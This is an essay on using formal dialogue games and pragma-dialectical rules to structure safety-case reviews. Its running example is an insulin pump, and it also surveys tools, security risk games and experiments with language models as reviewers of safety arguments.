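In the following dialogue, the developer has the same 400 tests and formal proof as before, with a few invented details about the motor. The parties use Prakken's most liberal rules with two of his optional additions, which require each party to keep its own store consistent and forbid it to challenge anything that store implies. The last column of the table shows whether the opening claim is in. Moves 6 and 12 attack a step of reasoning rather than a statement, and the table gives each a single entry in the store.

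| No. | Move | Replies to | Developer's store | Assessor's store | Claim in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer claims that in home use fewer than one dose in 100,000 exceeds maxDose (*safe*) | – | safe | empty | Yes |
| 2 | The assessor challenges *safe* | 1 | safe | empty | No |
| 3 | The developer argues for *safe*: no dose in 400 tests exceeded maxDose (*tests*), and the tests represent home use (*typical*) | 2 | safe, tests, typical | empty | Yes |
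| 4 | The assessor concedes *tests* | 3 | safe, tests, typical | tests | Yes |
| 5 | The assessor challenges *typical* | 3 | safe, tests, typical | tests | No |
| 6 | The assessor argues that 400 clean tests, even typical ones, only put the failure rate below about 0.75% at 95% confidence (*too few*) | 3 | safe, tests, typical | tests, too few | No |
| 7 | The developer concedes *too few* | 6 | safe, tests, typical, too few | tests, too few | No |
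| 8 | The developer retracts *typical*, since the glucose sensor worked perfectly in every test | 5 | safe, tests, too few | tests, too few | No |
| 9 | The developer gives a new argument for *safe*: the software provably never orders more than maxDose (*proof*), and the motor injects what the software orders (*motor*) | 2 | safe, tests, too few, proof, motor | tests, too few | Yes |
| 10 | The assessor concedes *proof* | 9 | safe, tests, too few, proof, motor | tests, too few, proof | Yes |
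| 11 | The assessor argues that the motor does not inject what the software orders (*not motor*), since in some tests it ran on after the stop signal (*overrun*) | 9 | safe, tests, too few, proof, motor | tests, too few, proof, overrun, not motor | No |
| 12 | The developer replies that this says nothing about the pump as sold, because the test rig had a prototype motor and the tests were not typical (*not typical*) | 11 | safe, tests, too few, proof, motor, not typical | tests, too few, proof, overrun, not motor | Yes |

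The figure in move 6 is based on the assumption that each dose has probability *p* of exceeding maxDose, independently of the others. The chance of 400 clean tests is then (1 − *p*)^400, which falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/400), or about 0.0075, which is one dose in 134. To support a rate below one in 100,000 in the same way, the developer would need about 300,000 clean tests.

The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the doses patients will receive, which is the developer's claim *typical*. The assessor therefore needs both move 5, to ask whether the tests are representative, and move 6, to show that they would fall far short even if they were. Once the developer retracts *typical* at move 8, not even the 0.75% bound holds for home use.

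The argument from testing is now finished, but the claim isn't, because at move 9 the developer gives a different answer to the assessor's first challenge. At the end the claim is in, but the assessor has not accepted it, since *safe* is not in her store. Under PPD's outcome rule, nobody would have won.

The developer's position is also weaker than it looks in the last column. Move 12 removes the evidence against the motor but supplies none for it. If the assessor challenged *motor*, the claim would be out again until the developer produced evidence, such as flow measurements on production pumps.

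### Replaying the end without retraction

If neither party may retract anything, the developer has to leave the assessor's challenge to *typical* unanswered at move 8, and goes straight to the argument from the proof. Moves 9 to 11 are the same as before, except that *typical* is still in the developer's commitment store.

Move 12 is now illegal because the developer cannot deny that the tests were typical while committed to saying that they were. The assessor can point to the test log if the developer challenges *overrun*, and the developer has no other evidence about the motor. The attack at move 11 stays in, so the claim is out and the assessor is winning, even though the pump and the evidence are the same as before.

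A ban on retraction also stops the developer from losing by withdrawing the main claim, so under a pure persuasion rule the parties would reach the turn limit with no winner.

A ban on retraction can discourage players from claiming too much, as the developer did in move 3. A developer who knew the claim would be permanent might have said only that the tests covered a typical range of glucose readings, which would not have conflicted with move 12. Prakken notes that free retraction lets a player in trouble retreat and try something else each time, so the dispute never gets resolved. As a compromise, his own rules let a party retract a statement only after the other party has challenged it.

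In safety work, a total ban on retraction would do more harm than good, because it would punish developers for admitting that a test was unrepresentative, which reviewers want them to do. The transcript already partly protects the assessor, since it still records move 3 after *typical* has been removed from the store. She can see that the developer relied on the tests when they looked favourable and disowned them when they did not, and she can ask about it.

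### Replaying the end with a duty to concede

Suppose we restore retraction and add a rule that the challenger must concede any statement she has no counterargument to. Asking "why?" no longer counts as an attack. After move 12 the assessor has no other evidence about the motor, so she must withdraw *not motor* and concede *motor*. She has already conceded *proof*, and *proof* and *motor* together imply *safe*, so she must concede that too.

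The developer has now won outright, with the main claim in the assessor's commitment store. But the rule bars the assessor from challenging *motor*, the only move that would have exposed the missing evidence. The record therefore shows agreement, whereas without the rule it would show a claim that stood but was still open to challenge.

Researchers in Toulouse and Liverpool have built protocols that place a similar duty on software agents, which must concede whatever their "acceptance attitude" allows. Prakken gives an example in which White believes p and claims it, while Black has no beliefs. Black must reason from its own beliefs and whatever White has said, so White's claim gives Black an argument for p, and Black's only legal move is to concede. An assessor with no independent data is in Black's position, and under such a protocol she would have to accept the safety case as soon as she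 read its main claim.

Prakken points out that the protocols could exclude the other party's commitments from this reasoning. That would help Black, but not an assessor who has some reason to believe the claim and no access to the evidence against it. Any duty to concede in a safety review should cover only statements whose support the challenger has had a fair chance to examine.

### Two logicians or two organisations

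All of these games look better suited to two logicians talking than to a company and a regulator who exchange documents for eighteen months. Each player is a single speaker who makes short, clearly labelled moves. A developer's reply to a regulator may contain forty points by several engineers who disagree with each other, and a sentence such as "we note the reviewer's comment" is neither a concession nor a retraction.

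A player in a dialogue game need not be a single mind, because commitments need not be beliefs. Moore and Hobbes point out that even machines can therefore take part, and so can organisations. A company can be committed to *typical* because an authorised person signed the report, even if half the test team has doubts.

Delay is harder to accommodate, and it rules out some games. PPD and DC expect an answer at the next turn. Prakken's strictest protocol passes the turn as soon as a speaker becomes the current winner, so an assessor who sent one objection would have to wait for the reply before sending another. Prakken also offers a looser version for parties who cannot reply immediately, as in parliamentary debate. A speaker may then make several attacks in one turn, and the other must answer all of them to become the current winner again. An assessor's list of comments works in much the same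 way.

The rules can also include deadlines. Bistarelli, Meo and Taticchi (2023), in *An Interleaving Semantics of the Timed Concurrent Language for Argumentation*, describe a programming language in which several agents add arguments to a shared store and remove them, and an agent can wait up to a deadline for a particular argument to appear. They use it to model a deliberation and a persuasion game between software agents. The formalism does not require two speakers to take strict turns, though it is unclear whether engineers would accept a game run this way.

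Longer exchanges give an opponent more chances to obstruct. In Prakken's framework, the opponent can always challenge the premises of the latest argument, and then the premises of the reply. Prakken suggests fixing some background knowledge that nobody may dispute, or letting a third party require the challenger to argue for her doubt. Either rule would limit an obstructive assessor, but it might also keep a careful assessor from raising doubts.

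Requiring players to name the target of each move also has a drawback. Prakken gives the example of a prosecutor who asks a witness several seemingly innocent questions before revealing that the answers conflict. An assessor might likewise ask whether the sensor was properly connected in all 400 tests, then whether patients' sensors come loose at home, and only then how the tests could be typical. If she had to announce her target at the first question, a developer could prepare the answers. DC has a question move that permits this kind of questioning, but it also lets the players stray from the issue.

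The rest of the objection is mostly about labour. Somebody has to break the documents into statements, decide which sentences are claims, and record which comment each reply answers. This is a lot of work for a large safety case, and software written for safety reviews is meant to reduce it. But part of the difficulty comes from the letters themselves. If nobody can tell whether "we note the reviewer's comment" concedes that 400 tests are too few, the regulator and the developer do not know what they have agreed, and they would have the same problem without a dialogue game.

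## Dialogue games built for reviewing safety and risk arguments

Someone has to find the argument in a safety case before anyone can play a dialogue game over it. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar et al., 2025) mentions a safety case for an air traffic control system that can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Tim Kelly calls the search for the argument "industrial archaeology". Reviewers may spend so much energy on this search that they have little left for the reasoning and end up criticising the presentation.

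A few research groups have designed dialogue games, or software based on them, to make reviews of safety and risk arguments more orderly. Nobody seems to have tested these directly by giving some reviewers the game and others the usual procedure, then counting the faults each group finds. The evidence consists of user trials of a prototype, theorems, invented examples and some recent experiments with language models.

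### The Argument Review Tool

The Argument Review Tool uses a new dialogue model that combines persuasion with information-seeking. Its designers wrote the model after comparing five existing ones, then built a prototype around it and improved it in several rounds.

The combination makes sense because in most persuasion games a participant can ask only whether the other party holds a given statement. These games have no obvious place for an assessor to ask which version of the software the developer tested.

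The designers tried the prototype with users and concluded that the dialogue approach was useful for safety review. User evaluations are better at showing whether people can work with a tool than whether it helps them catch more faults, because reviewers don't know which faults they have missed.

### Security assessment with an imagined attacker

Prakken, Ionita and Wieringa (2013), in *Risk assessment as an argumentation game*, designed a game for a team of security assessors. The team alternates between arguing, as defender, that a system meets a security requirement and trying, as attacker, to defeat that argument. The game has no rules against obstruction, such as a ban on repeating oneself, because all the players want a good design. Prakken and colleagues chose arguments over probabilities because security assessors have little time and mostly qualitative information, and have to allow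 for malice as well as accident.

The players share one record, which describes the design and its surroundings. Either player can add to the record, but only the defender can delete from it, because only the defender is responsible for the design. The defender can't delete anything the attacker has used. Exactly one argument for the requirement must stand after each of the defender's turns, and none can stand after each of the attacker's turns. When two arguments directly conflict, the attacker's need only be as strong as the defender's, but the defender's reply has to be stronger. This puts the burden of proof on the defender.

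Their example is a PIN entry device, the keypad customers use to type their PIN in shops and restaurants. The requirement is that the PIN stays confidential during a payment.

The defender opens by assuming that customers keep their PINs secret. The defender argues that if a PIN is secret when the customer types it, it is still secret when the keypad receives it.

The attacker replies that a fraudster might trick or force a customer into revealing the PIN. The defender's opening argument rests on an unsupported assumption, which ranks lowest in the game's ordering of reasons, so the attack succeeds and leaves no undefeated argument for the requirement.

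The defender then adds to the record the fact that no such attack succeeds. Prakken and colleagues describe this as transferring the responsibility to the customer. The attack fails, and the opening argument stands again without the defender having to repeat it.

The attacker then attacks a different step of the opening argument, arguing that the keypad has no cover to hide it from view, so the PIN may not be secret when the keypad receives it. The attacker also declares this reason stronger than the defender's rule about typing, and the opening argument is defeated again.

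In the fifth move the defender adds a cover to the device, replaces the old rule with one that applies only to covered keypads, and builds a new argument on it. The new argument stands, but the opening argument can never be reinstated because it depends on the old rule.

The claim was about a keypad without a cover and is now about a keypad with one. This may be the best possible outcome in a safety review, since a mechanical stop on the insulin pump could protect patients better than a cleverer argument about its software. But evidence about the old design doesn't necessarily apply to the new one, and the game has no rule that requires the defender to check whether it does.

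The third move is more worrying. Fraudsters do trick people out of their PINs, but the defender dealt with the problem by recording as a fact that they don't, and this version of the game doesn't let anyone attack a fact. This rule is harmless among colleagues who are agreeing on where the device's responsibility ends, but a vendor playing against a regulator could answer any attack that rested on an assumption by stating the opposite as a fact.

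Prakken and colleagues prove one theorem about the game. A dialogue is *logically completed* when the players have no legal move left that uses only what the record already contains, so that to continue they would have to add something or change the design. If a dialogue is logically completed and the defender's argument for the requirement stands, then the requirement is a justified conclusion from the record. "Justified" means that the argument survives every counterargument anyone could build from the record, including those nobody made.

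If the assessors stop before the dialogue is complete, the defender can be winning even though the conclusion is not justified. Suppose the record of the PIN device also stated that the shop has a camera above the till and that a camera above a keypad can see past its cover, but nobody had connected the two statements. Together they defeat the defender's last argument, and in a completed dialogue somebody would have put them together. If nobody had written anything about cameras, however, the dialogue could be completed with the threat still undiscovered.

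Prakken and colleagues expect players to leave a dialogue incomplete only in exceptional cases, because every move has to bear on the requirement. This seems too confident. The relevance rule stops players from going off topic but doesn't make them use every attack they have, and Prakken and colleagues also describe a game that ends when time is up. A long record could easily contain an unused attack. Since the record is in a formal language, software could search it for such attacks, which may be the most practical use of the theorem.

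Real assessors have not tested the game. Prakken and colleagues worked through the PIN example themselves to show that a formal version was feasible, and left the study of actual risk assessments to later work. They also assumed that players would not dispute which reasons are stronger. They say this holds for a fair number of assessments but perhaps not in general.

### Risk Agoras

A dispute about a chemical can involve many laboratories and several kinds of evidence, such as tissue cultures, animal experiments and studies of human populations. *Risk Agoras* (McBurney and Parsons, 2000) therefore defines a forum, named after the Greek public square, where any number of participants can argue over whether a chemical causes cancer.

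A participant can *propose* a claim, meaning she has an argument for it, or *assert* it, meaning she also finds the argument compelling. Either way, she has to show the argument if anyone asks. Others can contest the claim, its premises, the strength she gives it, or the rule of inference she used, such as one that extends findings in rats to people. When challenged, she can withdraw the claim or qualify it with an extra condition.

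The forum also has a commitment store for Nature, which makes no moves. The participants' arguments determine which claims the store contains, and each claim has a label.

| Nature's label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Open | Nobody has given an argument for the claim |
| Supported | Somebody has given an argument for it |
| Plausible | Somebody has given an argument that doesn't contradict itself |
| Probable | The same, and nobody has argued for the opposite claim |
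| Confirmed | The same, and nobody has argued against a premise either |
| Certain | The claim is a logical truth |

McBurney and Parsons illustrate the labels with an invented debate about a chemical X. The first participant claims that X causes cancer in people. The participant argues that X causes cancer in rats, and that a chemical that causes cancer in an animal species can be inferred to cause it in people. Nobody has objected yet, so the claim's label changes from Open to Confirmed.

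The second participant replies that the human body produces X naturally, and that chemicals the body produces don't cause cancer. The claim that X causes cancer and the claim that it doesn't are now both labelled Plausible. Another participant then points out that rats also produce X naturally and still get cancer from it. This refutes the premise about natural chemicals, but both claims are still labelled Plausible.

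The labels depend on which arguments people have made, regardless of whether those arguments survived. The claim that X is harmless is still Plausible even though it has lost its only support, and the claim that X causes cancer can't regain its old label because somebody once argued for the opposite. Under Prakken's rule from the previous section, the refuted objection would be out and the cancer claim would be in again. Under this scheme, a manufacturer could keep a warning about its product at a lower label indefinitely by making one coherent objection, even if that objection was refuted.

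The jump to Confirmed would be more harmful in a safety review, where critics are often absent. A developer's claim that the pump is safe would receive the second-highest label as soon as the developer gave a coherent argument for it, and would keep that label until somebody objected. McBurney and Parsons consider other ways of choosing the label, such as taking a vote or using the lowest label that any supporter of the claim gives it. But if the developer is the only participant, all of these methods reproduce the developer's opinion.

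They prove two theorems. The first is that the rules give the forum the ten properties they wanted, such as the right of any participant to challenge any claim. The second is that a claim is labelled Confirmed exactly when it has what they call a provisional proof, a consistent argument that nobody has attacked, provided that the participants eventually state every argument there is for any claim. This condition is stronger than Prakken and colleagues' completion, which covers only arguments from the record. Both theorems follow almost directly from the definitions.

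McBurney and Parsons expected the system to represent finished or ongoing debates, but not in real time. They suggested that it could expose gaps in the evidence, help outsiders learn about a dispute, and perhaps support decisions on whether to ban a chemical. They reported no trial with scientists or regulators.

### Language models as reviewers and challengers

Both formal games depend on someone thinking of the objection. Language models can produce objections with little effort, and by 2024 researchers were already using them to generate defeaters for safety arguments and rating the results.

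Yu and colleagues asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to review four published cases, including the safety case for a patient-controlled pain-relief pump. The criteria came from the standard for Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to diagram safety arguments. They covered whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence, whether the structure is well formed, whether the wording is complete and clear, and whether the argument is convincing or something defeats it. With three styles of prompt and five runs of each, the models produced 960 reviews. No developer responded to the reviews, so the models made only the opening move of a dialogue.

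Each model graded the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The average grades all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models agreed on individual cases only about as often as they would by chance. Yu and colleagues measured this agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when agreement is at chance level. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 across the twelve combinations of criterion and prompt.

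One of the researchers also graded the 960 reviews, again with 1 as the best mark. With step-by-step prompts, the models explained their objections well, averaging between 1.1 and 2.05 for informativeness. The same prompts averaged a weaker 2.7 to 3.55 for usefulness when the models assessed whether the argument was convincing, the criterion that matters most in a safety review. Some objections were about missing documents that the researchers had never given the models.

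The diagram in the pain-relief pump's safety case mistakenly gives the label G3 to two claims, one that the design mitigates the danger of too much of the drug and the other that it mitigates the danger of too little. Only the second claim has supporting evidence. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the first had no support, and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini wrongly reported that neither had any support. An assessor who passed on Gemini's comment would have wasted some of the developer's time and perhaps lost some credibility.

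These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Yu and colleagues concluded that models could help human reviewers but not replace them.

*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) describes a system in which a human expert states commitments and denials about a topic, and a language model plays the sceptic by looking for *tensions*, sets of statements that the expert can't reasonably hold together. The expert can respond by giving up a statement, rewording it, or contesting the tension. Only tensions that the expert accepts enter the resulting knowledge base. The program keeps each commitment and challenge as a separate entry on GitHub, a site for sharing code and tracking problems, so that a reader can trace every conclusion to the exchange that produced it.

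Allen tried the system on part of the specification for PROV-O, a vocabulary for recording where data came from. The expert had helped edit that family of specifications. The model extracted ten commitments from 350 words of text, then raised seven challenges. The session ended with 19 commitments, one retraction and no open tensions. Six of the seven challenges matched problems that the original working group had argued about, according to a history based on the group's 8,820 emails and 152 teleconferences.

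This is a good result for one session, although the history was published in 2015 and may have been in the model's training data. Allen makes clear that the session tested only whether the dialogue could organise what the expert already knew. Testing whether the model can find problems new to the expert would need a different experiment, perhaps with a less experienced person.

A safety review would also need the assessor, rather than the developer, to rule on contested tensions. Suppose the developer of the insulin pump says that the tests were typical of home use and that the sensor worked perfectly in all of them, and the model generates the objection that sensors come loose at home. Under Allen's protocol the developer could contest this tension, which would remove it from the list of open tensions but not from the history. A developer who needs a licence has a reason to dismiss good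 objections, which Allen's expert did not.

Allen points out that a spurious tension raised by the model wastes only one turn, while a tension it fails to raise leaves a gap that neither party can see. So a model can be a useful challenger even if many of its objections are poor, as long as a person judges them and nobody treats a lack of objections as approval.

Experiments on a related task suggest that asking the model to do the judging is riskier. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. The proposals were plans for experiments, not claims that a system is safe, but weighing them also requires judgment where there is no known correct answer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a language model. From these scores, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs in which one researcher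 was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at the low setting. The other models ranged down to about 41%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing on 92 pairs.

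Baig and colleagues found two biases that would matter in an adjudicator. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' estimated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, on a sample of only 18 pairs. A model with the second bias might favour a developer who answered each of the assessor's questions neatly over one with a safer system.

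### Whether discussion helps human reviewers

Baig and colleagues also measured the effect of a structured discussion on people's judgments, which is closer to the purpose of a dialogue game. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, whom that researcher had not talked to.

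Discussion alone did not improve overall agreement. Across all preferences between proposals written for the same question, agreement was 53% before the discussions and 49% after. Among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, it rose from 59% to 68%. These figures come from only 76 and 65 comparisons, so some of the rise may be luck. If the rise is real, the discussions may have done more to teach researchers which of their opinions deserved confidence than to improve those opinions.

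The transcripts suggest that a dialogue game could resolve disagreements caused by misreading or missing knowledge. In 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A well-aimed question can clear up either. Turn-taking rules won't settle disagreements where the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise (23%), or gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success (21%).

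Agreement is also the wrong measure for a safety review, since two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. A proper trial would count the faults that reviewers find. Yu and colleagues could not do this in general, because commercial and security concerns keep any reference set of correct reviews from the public. But they knew of structural mistakes in some of their cases, such as the repeated label in the pain-relief pump's diagram, so they could tell that the models consistently found at least half of the duplicates. Researchers could plant subtler faults in a published safety case, such as a set of tests in which the sensor always works, and then ask some reviewers to examine it under a dialogue game and others in their usual way.

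## Critical discussion: the pragma-dialectical rules applied to safety review

A developer could follow every rule of a dialogue game and still hint that a difficult assessor will get no more work from the company. The games have no rule against this because the hint is not a move in them, but pragma-dialectics does. In van Eemeren and Grootendorst's theory, the purpose of arguing is to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits, and any move that obstructs this is a fallacy, whether it is a mistake in logic or a threat.

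Pragma-dialectics treats arguing as a speech act, an act such as promising or asking that a person performs by speaking. Gascón, in *Brothers in arms*, explains that van Eemeren and Grootendorst borrowed this idea from the philosopher John Searle. To argue is to make a group of assertions that together count as an attempt to convince a listener that a *standpoint*, the claim in dispute, is acceptable. Visser (2016), in *A dialogue game for critical discussion*, describes other types of speech act, including requests for a defence, acceptances and clarifications. As in a dialogue game, the rules apply to what the parties say or write, whatever they believe.

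### The four stages of a review

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst call their ideal exchange a *critical discussion* and divide it into four stages. The *protagonist* defends a standpoint and the *antagonist* questions it. In a safety review, the proponent is the protagonist and the challenger is the antagonist.

In the *confrontation* stage, a difference of opinion emerges because someone doubts a standpoint or its holder expects someone to doubt it. A review of the insulin pump reaches this stage when the developer submits the safety case, even if the assessor has not opened it.

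In the *opening* stage, the parties work out what they already agree on, set the procedure and assign the roles. For the pump, this might be a planning meeting where the developer and the assessor agree on the value of maxDose and the kind of tests they will accept.

In the *argumentation* stage, the developer gives reasons and the assessor accepts or attacks them. One way to attack a reason is to question whether it is true, for example whether all 400 doses stayed below maxDose. The parties then check whether they accepted the statement in the opening stage. If they did not, they use a method they agreed on earlier, such as consulting the test log, or hold a smaller discussion about that statement alone. The other way is to accept the statement but question whether it supports the claim. The parties then identify the type of argument, here a step from a sample to all the doses that patients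 will receive, and work through its critical questions, such as whether the sample was representative.

In the *concluding* stage the parties establish the result together. Either the assessor withdraws her doubt or the developer withdraws the claim. If neither does, the difference of opinion remains unresolved, whatever the regulator decides.

Real reviews rarely run in this order. An assessor may discover in the ninth month that she and the developer never agreed on what "home use" covers, and they must then return to the opening stage. The model allows for this, because parties may pass through a stage without announcing it. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser's *Strategic Maneuvering* (2006) also lets an analyst rearrange the moves in a text by function, so an assumption on page 300 of a safety case can belong to the opening stage.

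### Why most reviews are non-mixed

In a *non-mixed* dispute, one party has a standpoint and the other only doubts it. In a *mixed* dispute, the parties hold opposite standpoints and each must defend its own.

Most safety reviews are non-mixed, like the exchange that Walton and Krabbe call a dissent. The developer has to claim that the pump is safe, but the assessor can advise against the licence simply because the case has not convinced her. She often could not defend an opposite standpoint, since the developer has the pumps, the test rig and the data.

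A developer may still try to give the reviewer a standpoint by saying, "If you think the pump causes overdoses, show us one." This is the fallacy of *shifting the burden of proof*. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002) gives an everyday example in which one speaker claims that journalists are getting more subjective and, when asked why, challenges the questioner to show that journalists are as objective as before. The questioner has claimed nothing and so has nothing to defend, and the move works only if the questioner accepts the burden.

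Parts of a review can still be mixed. In the dialogue about the pump, the developer claimed that the motor injects what the software orders, and the assessor argued at move 11 that it does not. Both then had a standpoint about the motor, although the dispute about the pump's safety remained non-mixed. The assessor could also have reduced her standpoint to a doubt. Garssen (2008), in *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks*, mentions disputes that become non-mixed in this way. An assessor whose evidence came from a prototype motor could do the same and still require the developer to show that the production motor works.

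When a regulator wants to withdraw a pump that patients already use, the dispute is likely to be mixed from the start, because the regulator is making a claim of its own.

### The ten rules

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst first wrote seventeen technical rules and later reduced them to fifteen. They also wrote a simpler list of ten for practical use. The table paraphrases the 2004 version of those ten. Its examples of breaches are invented and involve the pump.

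| Rule | In plain words | A breach in a safety review |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom | Do not stop the other party from putting forward a standpoint or a doubt | The company hints that an assessor who asks about the sensor will lose its business |
| 2. Obligation to defend | Defend your standpoint if asked | The developer answers a question about overdoses with "our engineers are satisfied" |
| 3. Standpoint | Attack only what the other party actually claimed | The assessor refutes the claim that the pump never fails, when the developer claimed only that no dose exceeds maxDose |
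| 4. Relevance | Defend a standpoint with arguments that bear on it | Asked about overdoses, the developer describes how many patients are waiting for the pump |
| 5. Unexpressed premises | Own up to what you left unsaid, and do not invent what the other party left unsaid | The developer argues from the tests to home use, then denies assuming that the two are alike |
| 6. Starting points | Do not misrepresent what both parties have accepted | The developer cites an "agreed" failure rate that the assessor never accepted |
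| 7. Validity | Do not present invalid reasoning as logically conclusive | "A safe pump would pass the tests. This pump passed. It follows that it is safe" |
| 8. Argument scheme | Use a suitable type of argument and apply it correctly | The developer infers that the pump is safe from an older model with a different motor |
| 9. Concluding | Drop a standpoint you failed to defend, and drop a doubt the other party has conclusively answered | The developer withdraws every argument for the claim and leaves the claim in the safety case |
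| 10. Language use | Do not write vaguely or twist the other party's words | The developer calls the risk "adequately controlled" and will not say what would be inadequate |

The case for these rules is that breaking any of them makes the dispute harder to resolve. *The Rabbit In The Hat* (2002) reports that, for van Eemeren and Grootendorst, the best test of this was that the rules exclude all the classical fallacies. The paper also restates each duty as a right of the other party. This form might suit a regulator better, since an assessor can invoke a right to have the developer acknowledge an unstated assumption.

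Van Eemeren and Grootendorst say that following the rules is necessary for resolving a difference of opinion but does not guarantee a resolution. They do not claim that a standpoint that survives the discussion must be true.

### Freedom to raise a doubt

Even a veiled threat can break the freedom rule. *The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (2002) gives the example of a speaker who tells someone to decide freely but to remember who their top clients are. Assessors who work for consultancies could easily hear something like this. A party can also break the rule by declaring a subject taboo or a standpoint beyond question. A developer who says that the motor "is not up for discussion" does the latter.

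The developer may have a better reason for refusing. Under the technical rules, a party who has successfully defended a standpoint does not have to defend it again against the same opponent with the same premises and discussion rules. If this assessor accepted the motor last year for the same use, the developer may refer her to that result. If she accepted it for hospital use and the pump is now going into people's homes, the premises have changed and her question is legitimate.

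Attacks on a person are harder to judge, because some are proper questions. Garssen distinguishes proper questions from improper attacks by what the target has said. If the developer argues that the pump is safe because its chief engineer says so, the assessor may ask whether the chief engineer has ever worked on insulin pumps. That is a critical question about an argument from authority. If the assessor asks how the pump behaves with a loose sensor and the developer replies that the assessor has never designed a pump, the reply breaks the rule. The assessor did not rely on her own expertise, so attacking it can only serve to silence her.

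*Conditions of Discussion*, a page from the French research laboratory ICAR, contrasts unlimited freedom to discuss with a right to discuss that has conditions attached. A review that had to hear every doubt from everyone would never end. The parties can agree on deadlines in the opening stage without much damage to the freedom rule, provided the deadlines apply to all doubts equally and a serious doubt that arrives late can still start a new discussion.

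### The duty to defend the claim

Once challenged, the developer has to defend the claim until the defence succeeds or the developer retracts it. This duty lapses if the challenger will not accept any shared premises or rules. An assessor who refuses to say what evidence would satisfy her therefore cannot object if the developer stops defending the claim.

People can evade this duty without openly refusing it. They may present the standpoint as self-evident ("clearly, the pump is safe") or offer a personal guarantee. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* explains that a guarantee is awkward to resist because the listener has to accept the claim or openly show distrust of the speaker. People may also word the standpoint so that nothing could count against it. "The pump is safe when properly used" can have this effect if the developer classes every overdose as improper use. An assessor can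 guard against this by asking for a list of proper uses before looking at any accidents.

In a mixed dispute, both parties have to defend their standpoints and need only settle who goes first. A party who treats the question of order as a question of which side has to defend its standpoint is again evading the duty to defend.

### Honesty about what both parties accepted

A party can break the starting-point rule by claiming an agreement that was never made or denying an earlier one. For example, the developer might write "as agreed, the prototype motor represents the production motor" when the minutes record only that the developer would test with a prototype. The assessor might accept the value of maxDose, then deny having done so after seeing that the pump stays below it.

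The rule causes trouble when an agreement turns out to be mistaken. Suppose the parties agreed on a value of maxDose and a new study shows that it is too high for children. Under the technical rules, neither party may question the agreed discussion rules during the discussion. They have to do that separately, in what Visser calls a meta-discussion. It makes sense to treat agreed facts and criteria the same way in safety work, where new information often arrives late. The assessor should say that she accepted the value in March, explain what has changed and ask to reopen the point. She then does not deny the earlier agreement, and the developer can see which parts of the argument need repair.

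### Withdrawing the claim, or the doubt

Under the concluding rule, a developer who fails to defend the claim that the pump is safe must withdraw it. The failed defence does not show that the pump is dangerous. Concluding that it does would be an *argument from ignorance*, as would concluding that the pump is safe because nobody has shown a danger. A regulator can therefore refuse a licence without accusing the company of making a dangerous product, which may make refusals easier to issue.

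The developer loses only when the assessor has successfully attacked every argument offered directly for the claim, so the developer would not have to withdraw the claim just because the argument from testing failed.

The rule also requires the assessor to drop a doubt once the developer has answered it by the method they agreed on, even if she still feels uneasy. But a defence counts as conclusive when the antagonist, here the assessor, has failed to attack it successfully, and she can fail because she is inexperienced or has too little time. The risk that she must accept a weak argument is smaller than under the duty to concede in some dialogue games, because she may first ask for reasons and test them.

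### Arguing to win within the rules

A company wants its pump approved as well as fairly examined. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser use the term *strategic manoeuvring* for the effort to win a discussion while remaining reasonable. Arguers do this by selecting which points to raise, adapting them to the audience, and choosing how to present them. This is not improper in itself, but it *derails* into a fallacy when the wish to win makes an arguer break a rule of critical discussion.

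Suppose the developer knows that the assessor trained in software. The developer therefore opens the safety case with the formal proof, which is the strongest argument and suits this reader, and draws it as a clear diagram. A later chapter reports the tests: "In 400 tests no dose exceeded maxDose. The sensor was correctly fitted throughout, and Chapter 7 deals with loose sensors." This wording makes the tests look as good as the facts allow. The framing stays within the rules because the safety case still states every premise, so the assessor can challenge any of them.

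Suppose the chapter says, "As the assessor accepted when she approved the test plan, the 400 tests represent home use." She approved the plan as a list of tests worth running and never agreed that they were typical of home use. The chapter therefore breaks the starting-point rule. The violation is easy to miss because it looks like reminding an opponent of a real concession, which is legitimate. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser explain that fallacies succeed because listeners presume an arguer is being reasonable and most fallacies resemble a sound counterpart.

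None of the ten rules requires a party to volunteer unfavourable evidence, so critical discussion, like persuasion dialogue, needs a separate duty to disclose. If the developer does not mention the perfect sensor, the unexpressed-premise rule helps only once the assessor asks, because the developer must then admit assuming that the tests resemble home use. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's general principle of honesty forbids asserting what one does not believe, but a developer can omit a fact without breaking it.

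Whether a move breaks a rule also depends partly on the setting. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser give the example of citing a legal code, which may settle a point in court but not in a public debate. Likewise, a developer may be able to settle a question about wiring by citing a standard that the regulator recognises, but patients at a public meeting could fairly ask why they should trust it.

### Whether ordinary people share the rules

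A rule that is good for resolving disputes could still be useless if the people arguing found it strange. Van Eemeren, Bart Garssen and Bert Meuffels therefore ran about 50 experiments between 1995 and 2008 on how people without training in argumentation judge 24 types of fallacy. They summarise the results in *The extended pragma-dialectical argumentation theory empirically interpreted* (2011).

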